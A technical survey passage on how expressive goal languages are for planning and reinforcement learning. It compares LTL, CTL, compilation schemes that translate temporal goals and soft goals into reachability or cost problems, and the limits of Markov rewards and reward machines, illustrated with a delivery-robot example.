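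Aminof and colleagues prove that LTL, LTLf+ and PPLTL+ can express exactly the same goals on infinite trajectories. The three languages can still differ greatly in how long a formula must be and how hard it is to compute a strategy from one. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses the two new languages for planning problems in which actions have random outcomes.

Goals written for program verification often need only part of this range. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 of the 55 patterns in one well-known catalogue and 13 of the 25 formulas in another collection are *obligations*, which combine only safety and guarantee goals. A planner restricted to obligations would therefore cover about half of either list, but it could not accept "the robot keeps returning to room 1".

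### Goals about what could happen

All the goals so far apply to one trajectory at a time. When actions have uncertain outcomes, one policy can produce many trajectories, and a user may care about all of them together. *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Pistore and Traverso, 2001) distinguishes requirements that a plan can enforce on all its possible executions from those it can enforce only on some.

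Computation tree logic (CTL) builds this distinction into its formulas by pairing every temporal operator with ∀ ("on all continuations") or ∃ ("on some continuation"). In CTL these symbols range over possible futures, whereas in LTLf+ they range over the initial stretches of one trajectory. Dos Santos and colleagues use a variant of CTL to state in the goal how reliable the policy must be.

Suppose the floor of room 3 is slippery, so that moving right sometimes leaves the robot where it is. A policy that tries once and then gives up satisfies ∃◇r₄, since the robot reaches room 4 on some continuation, but not ∀◇r₄, which requires the robot to get there whatever happens. A policy that keeps trying doesn't satisfy ∀◇r₄ either, because the robot could slip forever. But it does satisfy ∀□∃◇r₄, which requires that the robot can still reach room 4 at every moment on every continuation. Planning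 researchers call such a policy *strong cyclic*. It succeeds as long as the robot doesn't slip every time.

A record of what the robot did isn't enough to determine whether a policy satisfies ∃◇r₄, because the robot may have slipped and given up while following a policy that could have taken it to room 4. An assessor therefore has to classify policies as successes or failures for a CTL goal, but only trajectories for an LTL goal.

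No LTL formula can replace ∃◇r₄. A policy satisfies an LTL goal if every trajectory it can produce satisfies the formula, so removing one possible trajectory never makes a successful policy fail. But removing a trajectory can make a policy fail ∃◇r₄, if that trajectory was the only one that reached room 4. De Giacomo and Vardi note a related limit of linear-time logics like LTL, which can express that an action's preconditions must hold whenever the action happens but not that the action is possible.

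CTL cannot express some goals that LTL can. Suppose the parcel lies in room 4, and a colleague may borrow it once, at any time, and then returns it for good. On every trajectory, the parcel eventually stays in room 4 forever, so the LTL goal ◇□p₄ holds. The obvious CTL version, ∀◇∀□p₄, requires every trajectory to reach a point after which the parcel can no longer leave. The trajectory on which the colleague never borrows the parcel has no such point, because the colleague could still borrow it. By a standard theorem, no other CTL formula expresses this goal either.

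### A partial order of languages

Expressive power therefore gives a *partial order*, in which not every pair of languages can be ranked. For goals on finite trajectories, the languages above form a chain from least to most expressive: plain STRIPS goals, STRIPS goals with "not", arbitrary formulas over the last state, extended reachability goals, LTLf and LDLf. Each language after the first can express everything the previous one can, and more.

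Neither LTL nor CTL is more general than the other, since each can express a goal that the other can't. The same is true within LTL of a planner that accepts only safety goals and one that accepts only guarantee goals. No finite stretch of a trajectory can confirm the safety goal "the robot never enters room 1" or refute the guarantee goal "the parcel reaches room 4 at some point".

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the ways of stating an objective are also only partially ordered by what they can express. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them and finds five, including LTL and a method that computes rewards with a small automaton, that can each express a task the other four can't. The paper compares languages by which rankings of policies they can produce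 in each environment, and it ranks policies under LTL by the probability of satisfying the formula. Its order therefore need not agree with the one used here, which is based on sets of trajectories.

A measure based on goal languages can rank a planner that accepts all LDLf goals above one that accepts only LTLf goals. It can't rank a planner for LTL against a planner for CTL, but it can rank both below a planner for CTL\*, which contains both logics. Expressive power alone doesn't give a single score, because someone would still have to decide how much it matters to express "the parcel eventually stays in room 4 for good" compared with "it is always still possible to reach room 4".

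## Testing whether a richer language adds power

A user can sometimes get around a limit in the goal language by changing the world description, as Ernst and Newell did when they added a counter to the three-coins puzzle. The richer language is only a convenience if a program can always make such a change with little computation, but it adds power if the change makes the problem or its plans much larger. Planning researchers therefore test a new feature by trying to translate it into the simpler language and measuring how much the problem and its plans grow.

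The test needs a limit on how large the new world can be. Without one, every goal about trajectories up to some fixed length would count as a convenience, because each state of the new world could be a complete history of the old one. Any such goal is a set of histories, so it would be a reachability goal in the new world. The delivery world has 20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420 sequences of one, two or three states. But the trip with a stop in room 3 passes through seven states, and there are 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, sequences of that length alone, most of them impossible.

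### Why complexity classes cannot separate planning languages

*On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000) compares a family of planning languages. They range from plain STRIPS to a language that adds incomplete information about the state, arbitrary formulas in an action's preconditions, and *conditional effects*, which happen only if some condition holds when the action takes place. Deciding whether a plan exists is equally hard in all of them. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input.

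A fast translation exists between any two PSPACE-complete problems, so every problem in the richest language has a STRIPS counterpart that is solvable exactly when the original is. But the two problems' plans need not resemble each other. The STRIPS problem might simulate a computer searching for a plan for the original problem, so a one-action plan in the original could become a STRIPS plan with billions of actions.

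In 1995 Christer Bäckström proposed a stricter comparison, which Nebel describes. Under Bäckström's *ESP-reductions*, two languages are equally expressive if each can be translated into the other in polynomial time without changing the length of any plan. Bäckström showed that several variants of STRIPS are equivalent in this sense, as long as they have no conditional effects or arbitrary formulas. One such variant allows negative preconditions. If an action requires that the robot not hold the parcel, a translator can make it require a new atom, "empty-handed", instead. Every action that changes whether the robot holds the parcel must then also update the new atom, but the plans stay the same.

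Nebel thought this comparison too strict in two ways. It doesn't allow translations that make plans somewhat longer, though a user might accept them. It also limits the translator's running time, though a language can express something briefly even if the brief version takes a long time to find. To prove that a feature adds power, a researcher has to rule out every translator, however slow.

### Compilation schemes

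A planning problem in Nebel's framework has a domain D (the atoms and actions), an initial state I and a goal G. A *compilation scheme* turns it into a problem in another language:

(D, I, G) → (f(D), a(D) ∪ s(I), b(D) ∪ t(G))

Here f translates the domain, a and b add bookkeeping facts to the initial state and the goal, and s and t rewrite the facts that were already there. The scheme has to meet three conditions:

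- The new problem has a plan exactly when the old one does.
- The outputs of f, a and b are at most polynomially larger than D.
- The functions s and t rewrite one fact at a time, in polynomial time, without access to the actions.

Nebel then grades schemes by how much they can lengthen plans. Suppose the old problem has a plan of n actions. A scheme preserves plan length *exactly* if the new problem always has a plan of at most n + k actions, for some constant k. It preserves plan length *linearly* if the bound is cn + k, for constants c and k, and *polynomially* if the bound is a polynomial in n and the size of the problem.

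The function f may take any amount of time, but it never receives the initial state or the goal. Without this restriction, f could solve the whole problem and then output a tiny problem with the same answer, so every language would count as equally powerful.

### What a translator can and cannot remove

Suppose a panel has 20 switches and 20 lamps, all the lamps are off, and one action turns on every lamp whose switch is on. With conditional effects, this action needs 20 clauses of the form "if switch 3 is on, turn on lamp 3". A plain STRIPS action has the same effects every time, so a translator that wrote a separate action for each pattern of switches would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 actions. Gazen and Knoblock had published a translator whose output grows exponentially in this way in 1997, and nobody had proved that a better one was impossible.

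Nebel proved it for linear plan growth by a counting argument. Say the translated panel has 100 actions and needs at most two of them for each copy. That allows 1 + 100 + 100² = 10,101 plans for over a million patterns, so two patterns must share a plan. The two patterns differ somewhere, perhaps at switch 3. The shared plan has to turn on lamp 3 for the pattern with switch 3 on, and it then does the same for the other pattern, where the lamp should stay off. Larger panels only widen the gap, because the number of short plans grows polynomially and the number of patterns exponentially. (The full proof also has to stop a translator from hiding the answer in extra facts, and the rule about rewriting one fact at a time does that.)

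If plans may grow polynomially, a translator can remove conditional effects by handling the lamps one at a time. Nebel's general scheme checks each condition in its own action, records the result, and updates the state only after all the checks, because otherwise one effect could change the condition of another. The results also depend on conditional effects taking place all at once. If they took place one after another, a simple scheme could remove them and preserve plan length exactly.

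Allowing arbitrary formulas in preconditions adds further power. Suppose an action is possible only if an odd number of switches are on. A formula of moderate size can express this condition, but a language that only allows lists of atoms and negated atoms as conditions cannot test it in a fixed number of actions, even with conditional effects, unless the domain grows more than polynomially.

Nebel's proof turns plans into circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. If gates may have any number of inputs, a circuit of polynomial size and depth 7c + 2 can check whether a given plan of c actions with conditional effects reaches the goal. Under linear growth, a one-action plan becomes a plan with a constant number of actions, so the depth stays constant however many switches there are. There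 are only polynomially many such plans, and one more gate can combine the checks for all of them. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that no family of circuits with constant depth and polynomial size can tell whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, so no translation scheme with linear growth exists. With polynomial growth, a translator can again succeed by evaluating each part of the formula in a separate action, starting with the innermost parts.

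Only the combination of arbitrary formulas and incomplete information still adds power when polynomial growth is allowed. With this combination, checking a precondition requires showing that a formula is true in every state compatible with the planner's information, which can be as hard as deciding whether a formula is a logical truth. Nebel showed that no scheme can remove this combination unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

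Conditional effects therefore add power if plans may grow only linearly, but are a convenience if plans may grow polynomially. Nebel considered linear growth the more practical standard. Planners of the time could rarely find plans approaching 100 actions before the number of possibilities became too large to search, so a translation that turned a 10-action plan into a 200-action one was of little use.

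### Applying the test to goals

Nebel built the framework to compare ways of describing actions. In all of these languages, a goal is a set of atoms and negated atoms, and the function t can only rewrite the members of that set one by one. So t can't translate "room 3 before room 4", because a planner needs memory to pursue that goal, and only f can add memory to the domain. The framework can compare goal languages only if f takes the goal as input.

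This removes the safeguard against a translator that solves the problem first. One replacement is to require the translator to build the memory from the goal alone, before it has access to the actions or the initial state. The formula for "room 3 before room 4" doesn't show whether the robot can reach either room, so the memory can't contain the answer. A fast, fixed procedure then connects the memory to the actions.

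In Nebel's framework, one translated domain serves every initial state and every goal, so even a very slow translation might be worth the time. A domain that contains the memory for one temporal goal serves only that goal, so the translator has to rebuild the world description whenever the user changes the goal.

### From "room 3 before room 4" to a reachability goal

The memory usually takes the form of a *finite automaton*, a device with a fixed number of internal stages that moves between them as it processes a sequence. For every LTLf formula, there is an automaton that ends in an accepting stage exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. The automaton for the inspection goal, (¬p₄ U p₃) ∧ ◇p₄, needs four stages:

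- *Waiting*: the parcel has not yet lain in room 3 or room 4. If it lies in room 3, the stage changes to Inspected. If it lies in room 4, the stage changes to Failed.
- *Inspected*: the parcel has lain in room 3 but not in room 4. If it lies in room 4, the stage changes to Delivered.
- *Delivered*: the trajectory has satisfied the goal, and the stage never changes again.
- *Failed*: no continuation can satisfy the goal, and the stage never changes again.

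Delivered is the only accepting stage. The *product* of the automaton and the delivery world has one state for each pair of a world state and a stage, so it has 20 × 4 = 80 states. Twelve of these pairs are contradictory. Eight combine Waiting with a parcel lying in room 3 or 4, and four combine Inspected with a parcel lying in room 4. If the robot and the parcel start in room 2, the robot can reach all the other 68.

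The temporal goal is now the reachability goal "the stage is Delivered", which holds in 20 of the 68 states. If the parcel must also be in room 4 at the end, the goal holds in four. The trip with a stop looks like this in the product:

| Moment | Action just taken | Robot's room | Parcel | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | room 2 | Waiting |
| 1 | pick up | 2 | held | Waiting |
| 2 | right | 3 | held | Waiting |
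| 3 | put down | 3 | room 3 | Inspected |
| 4 | pick up | 3 | held | Inspected |
| 5 | right | 4 | held | Inspected |
| 6 | put down | 4 | room 4 | Delivered |

At moments 2 and 4, the robot is in room 3 holding the parcel. The original world has one state for both moments, but the product has two, so a planner can tell from the current state whether the robot still has to make the stop. The direct trip also ends with the robot and parcel in room 4, but its stage changes from Waiting to Failed when the robot puts the parcel down.

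The product has up to four times as many states, but its description is only slightly longer. The delivery world goes from nine atoms to 13, one more for each stage, and a few actions gain new effects. For example, putting the parcel down in room 3 now changes the stage to Inspected if it was Waiting. Every plan stays the same length, so the translation meets the strictest of Nebel's three grades.

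The translation uses conditional effects, which a plain STRIPS planner doesn't support. For one automaton, the translator could avoid them by making a copy of the action for each stage. If there were ten such goals, each with a four-stage automaton, an action that could affect all ten automata might need 4¹⁰ copies, or over a million.

### Automata and past-looking formulas

Baier and McIlraith (2006), in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search*, automated this construction for a version of LTL on finite trajectories. Their automata are nondeterministic, so several stages can be active at once. Their translator adds one atom per stage, and the new goal is that at least one accepting stage is active at the end. In the worst case, an automaton is exponentially larger than its formula, but the translator often avoids this by building a separate automaton for each part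 of a goal joined by "and".

Baier and McIlraith gave the translated problems to FF, a fast planner for reachability goals, and compared it with TLPLAN, which handles temporal goals directly by discarding partial plans that violate them. FF solved 13 of 16 robot problems and TLPLAN solved 10. On the last problem that both solved, translation took 0.04 seconds and FF took another 0.07, while TLPLAN took 17.5 seconds, or 0.4 with hand-written search advice. FF's plan was longer, with 32 actions to TLPLAN's 14. But FF had a heuristic for estimating the distance to a goal, and translation let it use that heuristic on goals its programmers had not planned for.

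*Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals* (Torres and Baier, 2015) avoids the exponential growth by using *alternating automata*, which can split a condition into several that must all hold. With this method, the planner makes the automaton's choices while it plans, as *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) explains. The translated problem is only polynomially larger, but plans get longer because the planner has to insert extra actions between the real ones to update the automaton.

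Changing the goal language can avoid both problems. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) treats goals that describe the past as seen from the last moment, such as "the parcel lies in room 4 now and once lay in room 3". The planner only has to track whether certain parts of the formula were true at the previous moment. In this example, it tracks one fact, "the parcel has lain in room 3". The number of new atoms grows linearly with the length of the formula, and the actions stay the same apart from their effects on these atoms. This helps only if the user can state the goal in terms of the past without making it much longer.

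### TCORE and its lifted successors

Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021) gave up generality for speed in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*. Their translator, TCORE, accepts only five kinds of temporal condition from PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A condition can require a formula to hold always, at some time, or during at most one unbroken stretch, or require one formula to hold before or after another.

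TCORE uses *regression* instead of automata. Regression works out what must be true before an action for a given formula to be true after it. For "room 3 before room 4", TCORE adds the atom "seen", which becomes true when the robot puts the parcel down in room 3. It also makes "seen" a precondition for putting the parcel down in room 4, so no plan can break the condition. TCORE therefore needs no Failed stage, and the delivery world grows from 20 states to at most 40.

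Bonassi and colleagues tested the translators on 416 problems. To create these, they ran planners on competition problems with optional preferences and turned the preferences that the resulting plans satisfied into strict conditions. LAMA, a planner for reachability goals, solved 311 of the problems when they were translated with TCORE, 235 with the automata of Baier and McIlraith, and 19 with the polynomial method of Torres and Baier. Three planners that handle such conditions without translation solved 228, 143 and 50.

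TCORE did worse than the automata in one domain, TPP, where it led to 22 solutions compared with 58 for the automata. TCORE first has to *ground* the problem, which means replacing an action such as "move block x onto block y" with a separate action for every pair of blocks. On several TPP problems, it ran out of time or memory before finishing. The automaton translator skips this step because it works on the original actions with their variables.

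Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) removed this step in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*. Their first method, LiftedTCORE, applies regression to actions that still contain variables, and its plans are the same as those for the original problem. The second, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), does not use regression. It adds the same checks to every action, so it detects a violation one step late and then blocks all further actions. Because of this delay, each plan must end with a special action that checks the last state. This adds one action regardless of the plan's length, so LCC still preserves plan length exactly by Nebel's definition.

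On 280 new problems, the domains translated by LCC and LiftedTCORE had seven or eight actions on average, while TCORE's had about 21,000. The number of problems solved was still similar, at 246 with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. A version of the Baier and McIlraith translator led to 158 solutions, largely because it could not handle two of the seven domains. On the 200 problems in the other five domains, the totals were 158 with that translator, 173 each with LCC and TCORE, and 165 with LiftedTCORE.

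Mantenoglou and colleagues also tested four of the five domains from 2021, where some problems have hundreds of conditions. TCORE led to 227 solutions, the automata to 161, LCC to 49 and LiftedTCORE to 39. The lifted translators could not run on one of the four domains because of a software incompatibility. When a domain has only a few actions, each must include checks for many conditions, and LAMA often ran out of memory before it began to search. TCORE has thousands of actions but changes only the few that are relevant to each condition.

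### Robots that generate objects while they plan

A translator that grounds the problem needs to know every object in advance, but some robot planners generate possible grasps, positions and paths during the search. For these planners, *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) returns to automata. Its translator, SAM-TD, regresses the automaton's conditions through the original actions and updates every automaton as part of the robot's own actions. It adds no actions, partly because they would change the meaning of "next" in the goal.

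SAM-TD also adds an atom called Valid, which the goal requires. An action that breaks a temporal condition deletes this atom, and no action can restore it, so the planner's heuristic immediately detects a dead end. Zaman and Neary tried a variant that used preconditions to block such actions instead. The planner's preprocessor splits a complicated precondition into simple alternatives and makes a copy of the action for each combination. With d alternatives for each of m conditions, this can produce dᵐ copies, and the variant ran out of time or memory with far fewer conditions than SAM-TD could handle. This growth illustrates in practice Nebel's result that formulas in preconditions are hard to remove.

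They also compared seven translators on 30 ordinary planning problems, made from six published tasks, each with five different numbers of conditions. LAMA produced all the solutions in the table below.

| Translator | 2021, of 416 | 2025, of 280 | 2026, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic automata (2006) | 235 | 158 | 30 |
| Alternating automata (2015) | 19 | not tested | 15 |
| TCORE (2021) | 311 | 245 | 30 |
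| Pure-past formulas (2022) | not tested | not tested | 30 |
| LiftedTCORE (2025) | not tested | 238 | 22 |
| LCC (2025) | not tested | 246 | 22 |
| SAM-TD (2026) | not tested | not tested | 30 |

The polynomial method has the better guarantee about the size of the translated problem of the two automaton methods tested in 2021, but it led to far fewer solutions. A limit on growth shows that a translation is possible in principle, but a planner may still be unable to search the result.

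### Was the simple planner already general?

LAMA accepts only reachability goals, so it belongs at the bottom of the scale of goal languages. But if a translator first converts temporal goals into reachability goals, LAMA can find plans for them, and it often does better than planners written for temporal goals. Soft goals do not clearly distinguish LAMA from those planners either, since Percassi and Gerevini (2019) translate those away too in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*. These results might seem to show that LAMA was as general as the temporal planners all along and that the scale measures only how goals are written.

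The rule about fixing the world description first gives a different answer. An assessor who hands LAMA the 20-state delivery world can't give it the inspection goal, but can give that goal to LAMA and a translator together. So only the combination is a search process that accepts temporal goals. The combination can change the world description internally, as long as it does so for any goal without help. If a person had to design the four stages for each new goal, some of the generality would come from that person.

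The translator also accounts for much of what the combination achieves. In the 2021 tests, changing only the translator raised the number of solutions LAMA found on the same problems from 19 to 311. Saying that LAMA could already solve these problems "given a translator" leaves out most of the explanation.

Some goals can't be translated this way. Checking "The robot spends as many moments in room 1 as in room 3" requires a count with no upper limit, which no finite automaton can keep. If trajectories have at most 100 moments, a counter from −100 to 100 is enough, which multiplies the number of states by up to 201. A trajectory that satisfies "The robot keeps returning to room 1" has no last state to test, so a translator would have to change what counts as a plan as well as the world. The automaton also follows only one trajectory, which is not enough to check a CTL goal.

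Among goals that can be translated, those that need a more expressive language don't always need more memory. "Never enter room 1" needs none, because the translator can remove the moves into that room. "Room 3 before room 4" needs one extra atom under TCORE. Requiring the robot to be in room 1 at every second moment also needs only one, which switches on and off with each action. LTLf can't express this last goal when the robot is free to wait, yet translating it takes fewer extra atoms than translating many goals that LTLf can express.

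## Goals that come in degrees: preferences, soft constraints and rewards

A goal that comes in degrees ranks trajectories, or the policies that produce them, from better to worse. A goal that only accepts or rejects trajectories is no help when no trajectory can satisfy it. If a robot's battery lasts for nine deliveries, a planner asked for ten correctly returns no plan, although the user would rather have nine than none. Such a goal also treats a quick delivery and a slow one as equal successes.

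### Preferences in PDDL3

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the standard planning language for that year's planning competition. Their extension lets a user label a condition on the last state or on the whole trajectory as a *preference*. A plan that violates a preference is still valid, but the user can attach a penalty to the violation. This preference asks that each tourist be in Paris at some moment:

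```
(forall (?x - tourist)
   (preference VisitParis (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

The expression `(is-violated VisitParis)` counts the tourists who never get to Paris. The user gives it a weight in a formula that the planner tries to minimise. Suppose the formula adds 10 for each unit of fuel and 6 for each violation. A plan that burns three units and leaves out two of the three tourists scores 3 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 42. A plan that burns four units and takes everyone is better, because it scores 40. But if the user moves `forall` inside the preference, all the tourists share a single preference. The first plan then violates it once and scores 36, so it becomes the better plan.

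A single preference is either satisfied or violated, so a delivery that misses its deadline by a minute incurs the same penalty as one that misses it by a day. Users can express degrees by combining several preferences. In one competition problem, a depot can hold up to four levels of each type of goods, and three preferences with weights 12, 10 and 8 apply to each type. An empty depot violates all three, for a penalty of 30. At levels one, two and three, it violates only one preference, and the penalties are 12, 10 and 8 respectively. A full depot incurs no penalty.

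Weights can be difficult to choose. A preference that should come before any saving in fuel needs a weight greater than the most fuel a plan could save, which the user may not know. In the delivery world, a plan for an end-state goal never has to visit any of the 20 states twice, so it needs at most 19 actions, and a weight of 20 is enough if each action uses one unit of fuel. When the most a plan could save is unknown, Gerevini and Long suggest minimising the number of violations plus 1 − 1/T, where T is the plan's total time. Since 1 − 1/T is always below 1, time only breaks ties between plans with the same number of violations, provided every plan takes at least one unit of time.

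### Turning soft goals into action costs

A *soft goal* is a condition on the last state that the planner may leave unmet at a stated price. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, define a plan's utility as the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. Maximising utility seems to require both a choice of which soft goals to pursue and a cheap plan for achieving them. Keyder and Geffner show that an ordinary planner that minimises action costs can handle both, once a translator has made these changes:

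1. Add an action called *end*, which costs nothing and rules out all ordinary actions from then on.
2. For each soft goal, add a *collect* action, which costs nothing but is possible only after *end* and only if the soft goal is true.
3. For each soft goal, add a *forgo* action, which is possible only after *end* and only if the soft goal is false. It costs as much as the soft goal is worth.
4. For each soft goal, add a compulsory goal that the plan has "settled" it, which either *collect* or *forgo* makes true.

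Every plan now pays for its actions and for the soft goals it misses:

translated cost = action costs + value of unmet soft goals = value of all soft goals − utility

The value of all soft goals is the same for every plan, so the cheapest plan is also the one with the highest utility.

Suppose the robot starts in room 1, the parcel starts in room 3, and every ordinary action costs 1. Ending with the parcel in room 4 is worth 10, and ending with the robot in room 1 is worth 4.

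| Plan | Action costs | Value achieved | Utility | Translated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Deliver and stay in room 4 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Deliver and return to room 1 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |

A plan that achieves neither soft goal has to move the robot for no benefit, so it costs at least 15. The best plan is therefore "right, right, pick up, right, put down, left, left, left", followed by *end* and two *collect* actions. If returning were worth only 2, the three moves back would cost more than the reward, so the robot should stay in room 4.

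The same method handles penalties, because a penalty of 10 for ending in some condition is equivalent to a value of 10 for avoiding it. It can also handle preferences over trajectories if an automaton first turns each one into a condition on the last state. The translation adds one action per soft goal, plus *end*, to each plan, so by Nebel's standards plan growth is polynomial rather than constant.

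Among planners that guarantee the best plan, the best cost-minimising planner solved 78 of 180 competition problems after translation, while the winner of the competition's soft-goal track solved 71 of the originals. Among planners without that guarantee, LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on 97 of 110 translated problems, and the best soft-goal planner did so on 34. An earlier comparison by another group had favoured a soft-goal planner. Keyder and Geffner attribute that result partly to the group's cost-based planner, whose uninformative heuristic led it to forgo every soft goal. The group had also let the planner settle the soft goals in any order, which made the search much larger.

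Soft goals therefore add no expressive power to a planner that minimises action costs, but they do add some to a planner that looks for any valid plan. When there are no compulsory goals, such a planner can solve every translated problem by doing nothing and forgoing every soft goal that isn't already met. A tester has to compare the costs of the plans, because any planner that returns a plan will appear to have succeeded.

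### Reward functions as goal statements

A price for each plan is enough when the planner knows what its actions will do. If outcomes are random, the user also has to compare gambles, such as a certain delivery to room 3 and an even chance of a delivery to room 4. Reinforcement learning usually handles this with a reward function, which assigns a number to every transition. It ranks a policy π by its expected total reward:

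V(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward function is *Markov* if each reward depends only on the latest transition.

Some measures of intelligence treat the reward as part of the environment, but it can also serve as a goal statement. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences it produces between policies. Doubling every reward leaves those preferences unchanged, but other edits can change them by accident. If a user rewards the robot for every step to the right to hurry it towards room 4, it can collect more reward by shuttling between rooms 3 and 4 forever. Penalizing every step to the left removes the incentive. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues that extra rewards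 may change the best policy unless they are balanced in this way.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that for each kind, some environment has a task that no Markov reward function can express. For example, no such function can express "always move in the same direction, whichever it is" for a robot on a grid.

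A two-room version of another of their examples shows why. A robot alternates between rooms 1 and 2, and on each visit it presses either a red or a blue button. The buttons don't affect where it goes. A policy is a fixed choice of button for each room, and the task is to use different colours in the two rooms. Let r₁ and b₁ be the total discounted rewards the robot earns in room 1 by always pressing red or always pressing blue, and let r₂ and b₂ be the same for room 2. The acceptable policies are worth r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, and the unacceptable ones are worth r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs add up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. This happens because the reward function values each press separately, while the task depends on whether the colours in the two rooms differ.

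Another of their counterexamples is less damaging. A task may require a particular action in a room the robot never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same trajectories, so no goal about trajectories could distinguish them either.

Abel and colleagues can find a suitable reward function for any finite environment, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. The user may then have to write a new reward function when the environment changes, even if the task stays the same.

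### Adding memory to the reward

A *reward machine* solves the problem in the button example by using a finite automaton with a reward function for each move between its stages. A press in room 1 moves the machine from Start to Red or Blue. A press of the other colour in room 2 gives a reward of 1, and any press there returns the machine to Start. Both acceptable policies receive a reward of 1 on every second press, and the others receive nothing. A machine with only one stage is an ordinary Markov reward function, so reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can.

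If the world description weren't fixed, the user could instead add the colour of the last press to the state, and a Markov reward would be enough.

Reinforcement learning often handles temporal goals in a similar way. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains that most methods for LTL goals construct a reward for the product of the formula's automaton and the environment. Shao adds that earlier methods that guaranteed an optimal policy needed a great deal of data, and that it was unclear how to choose the settings on which the guarantee depended.

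Another fix is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. In the button example, one reward can count red presses and another can count blue presses, and a policy is acceptable if it reaches a minimum on both.

### How 17 formalisms compare

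The table lists 11 of the 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare by the policy rankings each formalism can produce. Each of the other six is equivalent to one in the table.

| Formalism | How it ranks policies | What it can express from the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected discounted total | none |
| Limit average rewards | Average reward in the long run | none |
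| LTL | Probability of satisfying a formula | none |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted total, with finite memory | Markov rewards |
| Regularised rewards | Expected discounted total, adjusted for the probabilities with which the policy chooses actions | Markov rewards |
| Outer nonlinear rewards | Any function of the expected discounted total | Markov rewards |
| Functions of trajectories | Expected value of any score for whole trajectories | Markov rewards, limit averages, LTL, reward machines |
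| Functions of trajectory lotteries | Any score for the probability distribution over trajectories | everything |
| Orderings of trajectory lotteries | Any ranking of those distributions | everything |
| Functions of policies | Any score for policies | everything except orderings of trajectory lotteries |
| Policy orderings | Any ranking of policies | everything |

For any two of limit averages, LTL, reward machines, regularised rewards and outer nonlinear rewards, each can express goals that the other can't. LTL can't strictly rank deliveries made in five, seven and nine moves, because each trajectory either satisfies the formula or doesn't. Limit averages can't favour the fastest of these deliveries if the robot behaves the same way forever afterwards in all three cases.

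Reward machines can't express some goals for which a tiny change in policy makes a sudden difference. Suppose a policy leaves room 1 with probability p at each step. The robot is certain to leave eventually if p is above 0, however small, but never leaves if p is 0. LTL can rank all policies with p above 0 equally and the one with p = 0 below them. A discounted total reward changes continuously with p, so no reward machine can produce this ranking.

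Even functions of trajectories can't express "deliver with a probability of at least one half, and beyond that I don't mind". Scoring deliveries above failures would keep rewarding higher probabilities past one half, but outer nonlinear rewards can apply a cut-off to the expected total. Functions of trajectories also can't express the goal that a guard robot turn left or right with equal probability. With a single choice to make, the expected score changes linearly with the probability of turning left, so it can't peak in the middle. Regularised rewards can express this goal because they depend on the probabilities themselves.

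Functions of trajectory lotteries can express all of these goals. An equivalent formalism combines the expected totals of many reward functions. To match every ranking, it may need one reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which would be 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 in the delivery world.

Higher up the table, there are again two kinds of goal that can each express something the other can't. A function that gives each policy a single number can separate two policies that differ only in a room the robot never reaches, which no ranking of trajectory lotteries can do. But a ranking of lotteries can always put safety first and use speed only to break ties, and a function of policies can't always represent such a ranking. Policy orderings are the most expressive, but only because the user supplies the whole ranking as the goal.

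Neither Markov rewards nor LTL can express everything the other can, so the rough scale that put rewards above conditions over time doesn't rank expressive power. An assessor can still rank some pairs, such as reward machines above Markov rewards, but even these comparisons depend on which policies are allowed. Subramani and colleagues consider policies that look only at the current state. For these policies, ranking by how often a policy makes each transition, with later transitions discounted, is equivalent to ranking trajectory lotteries. If policies can also remember the past, ranking by discounted transition frequency can no longer express everything that reward machines can.

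### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If it is true, a search process that accepts every reward function accepts every goal, despite the counterexamples above.

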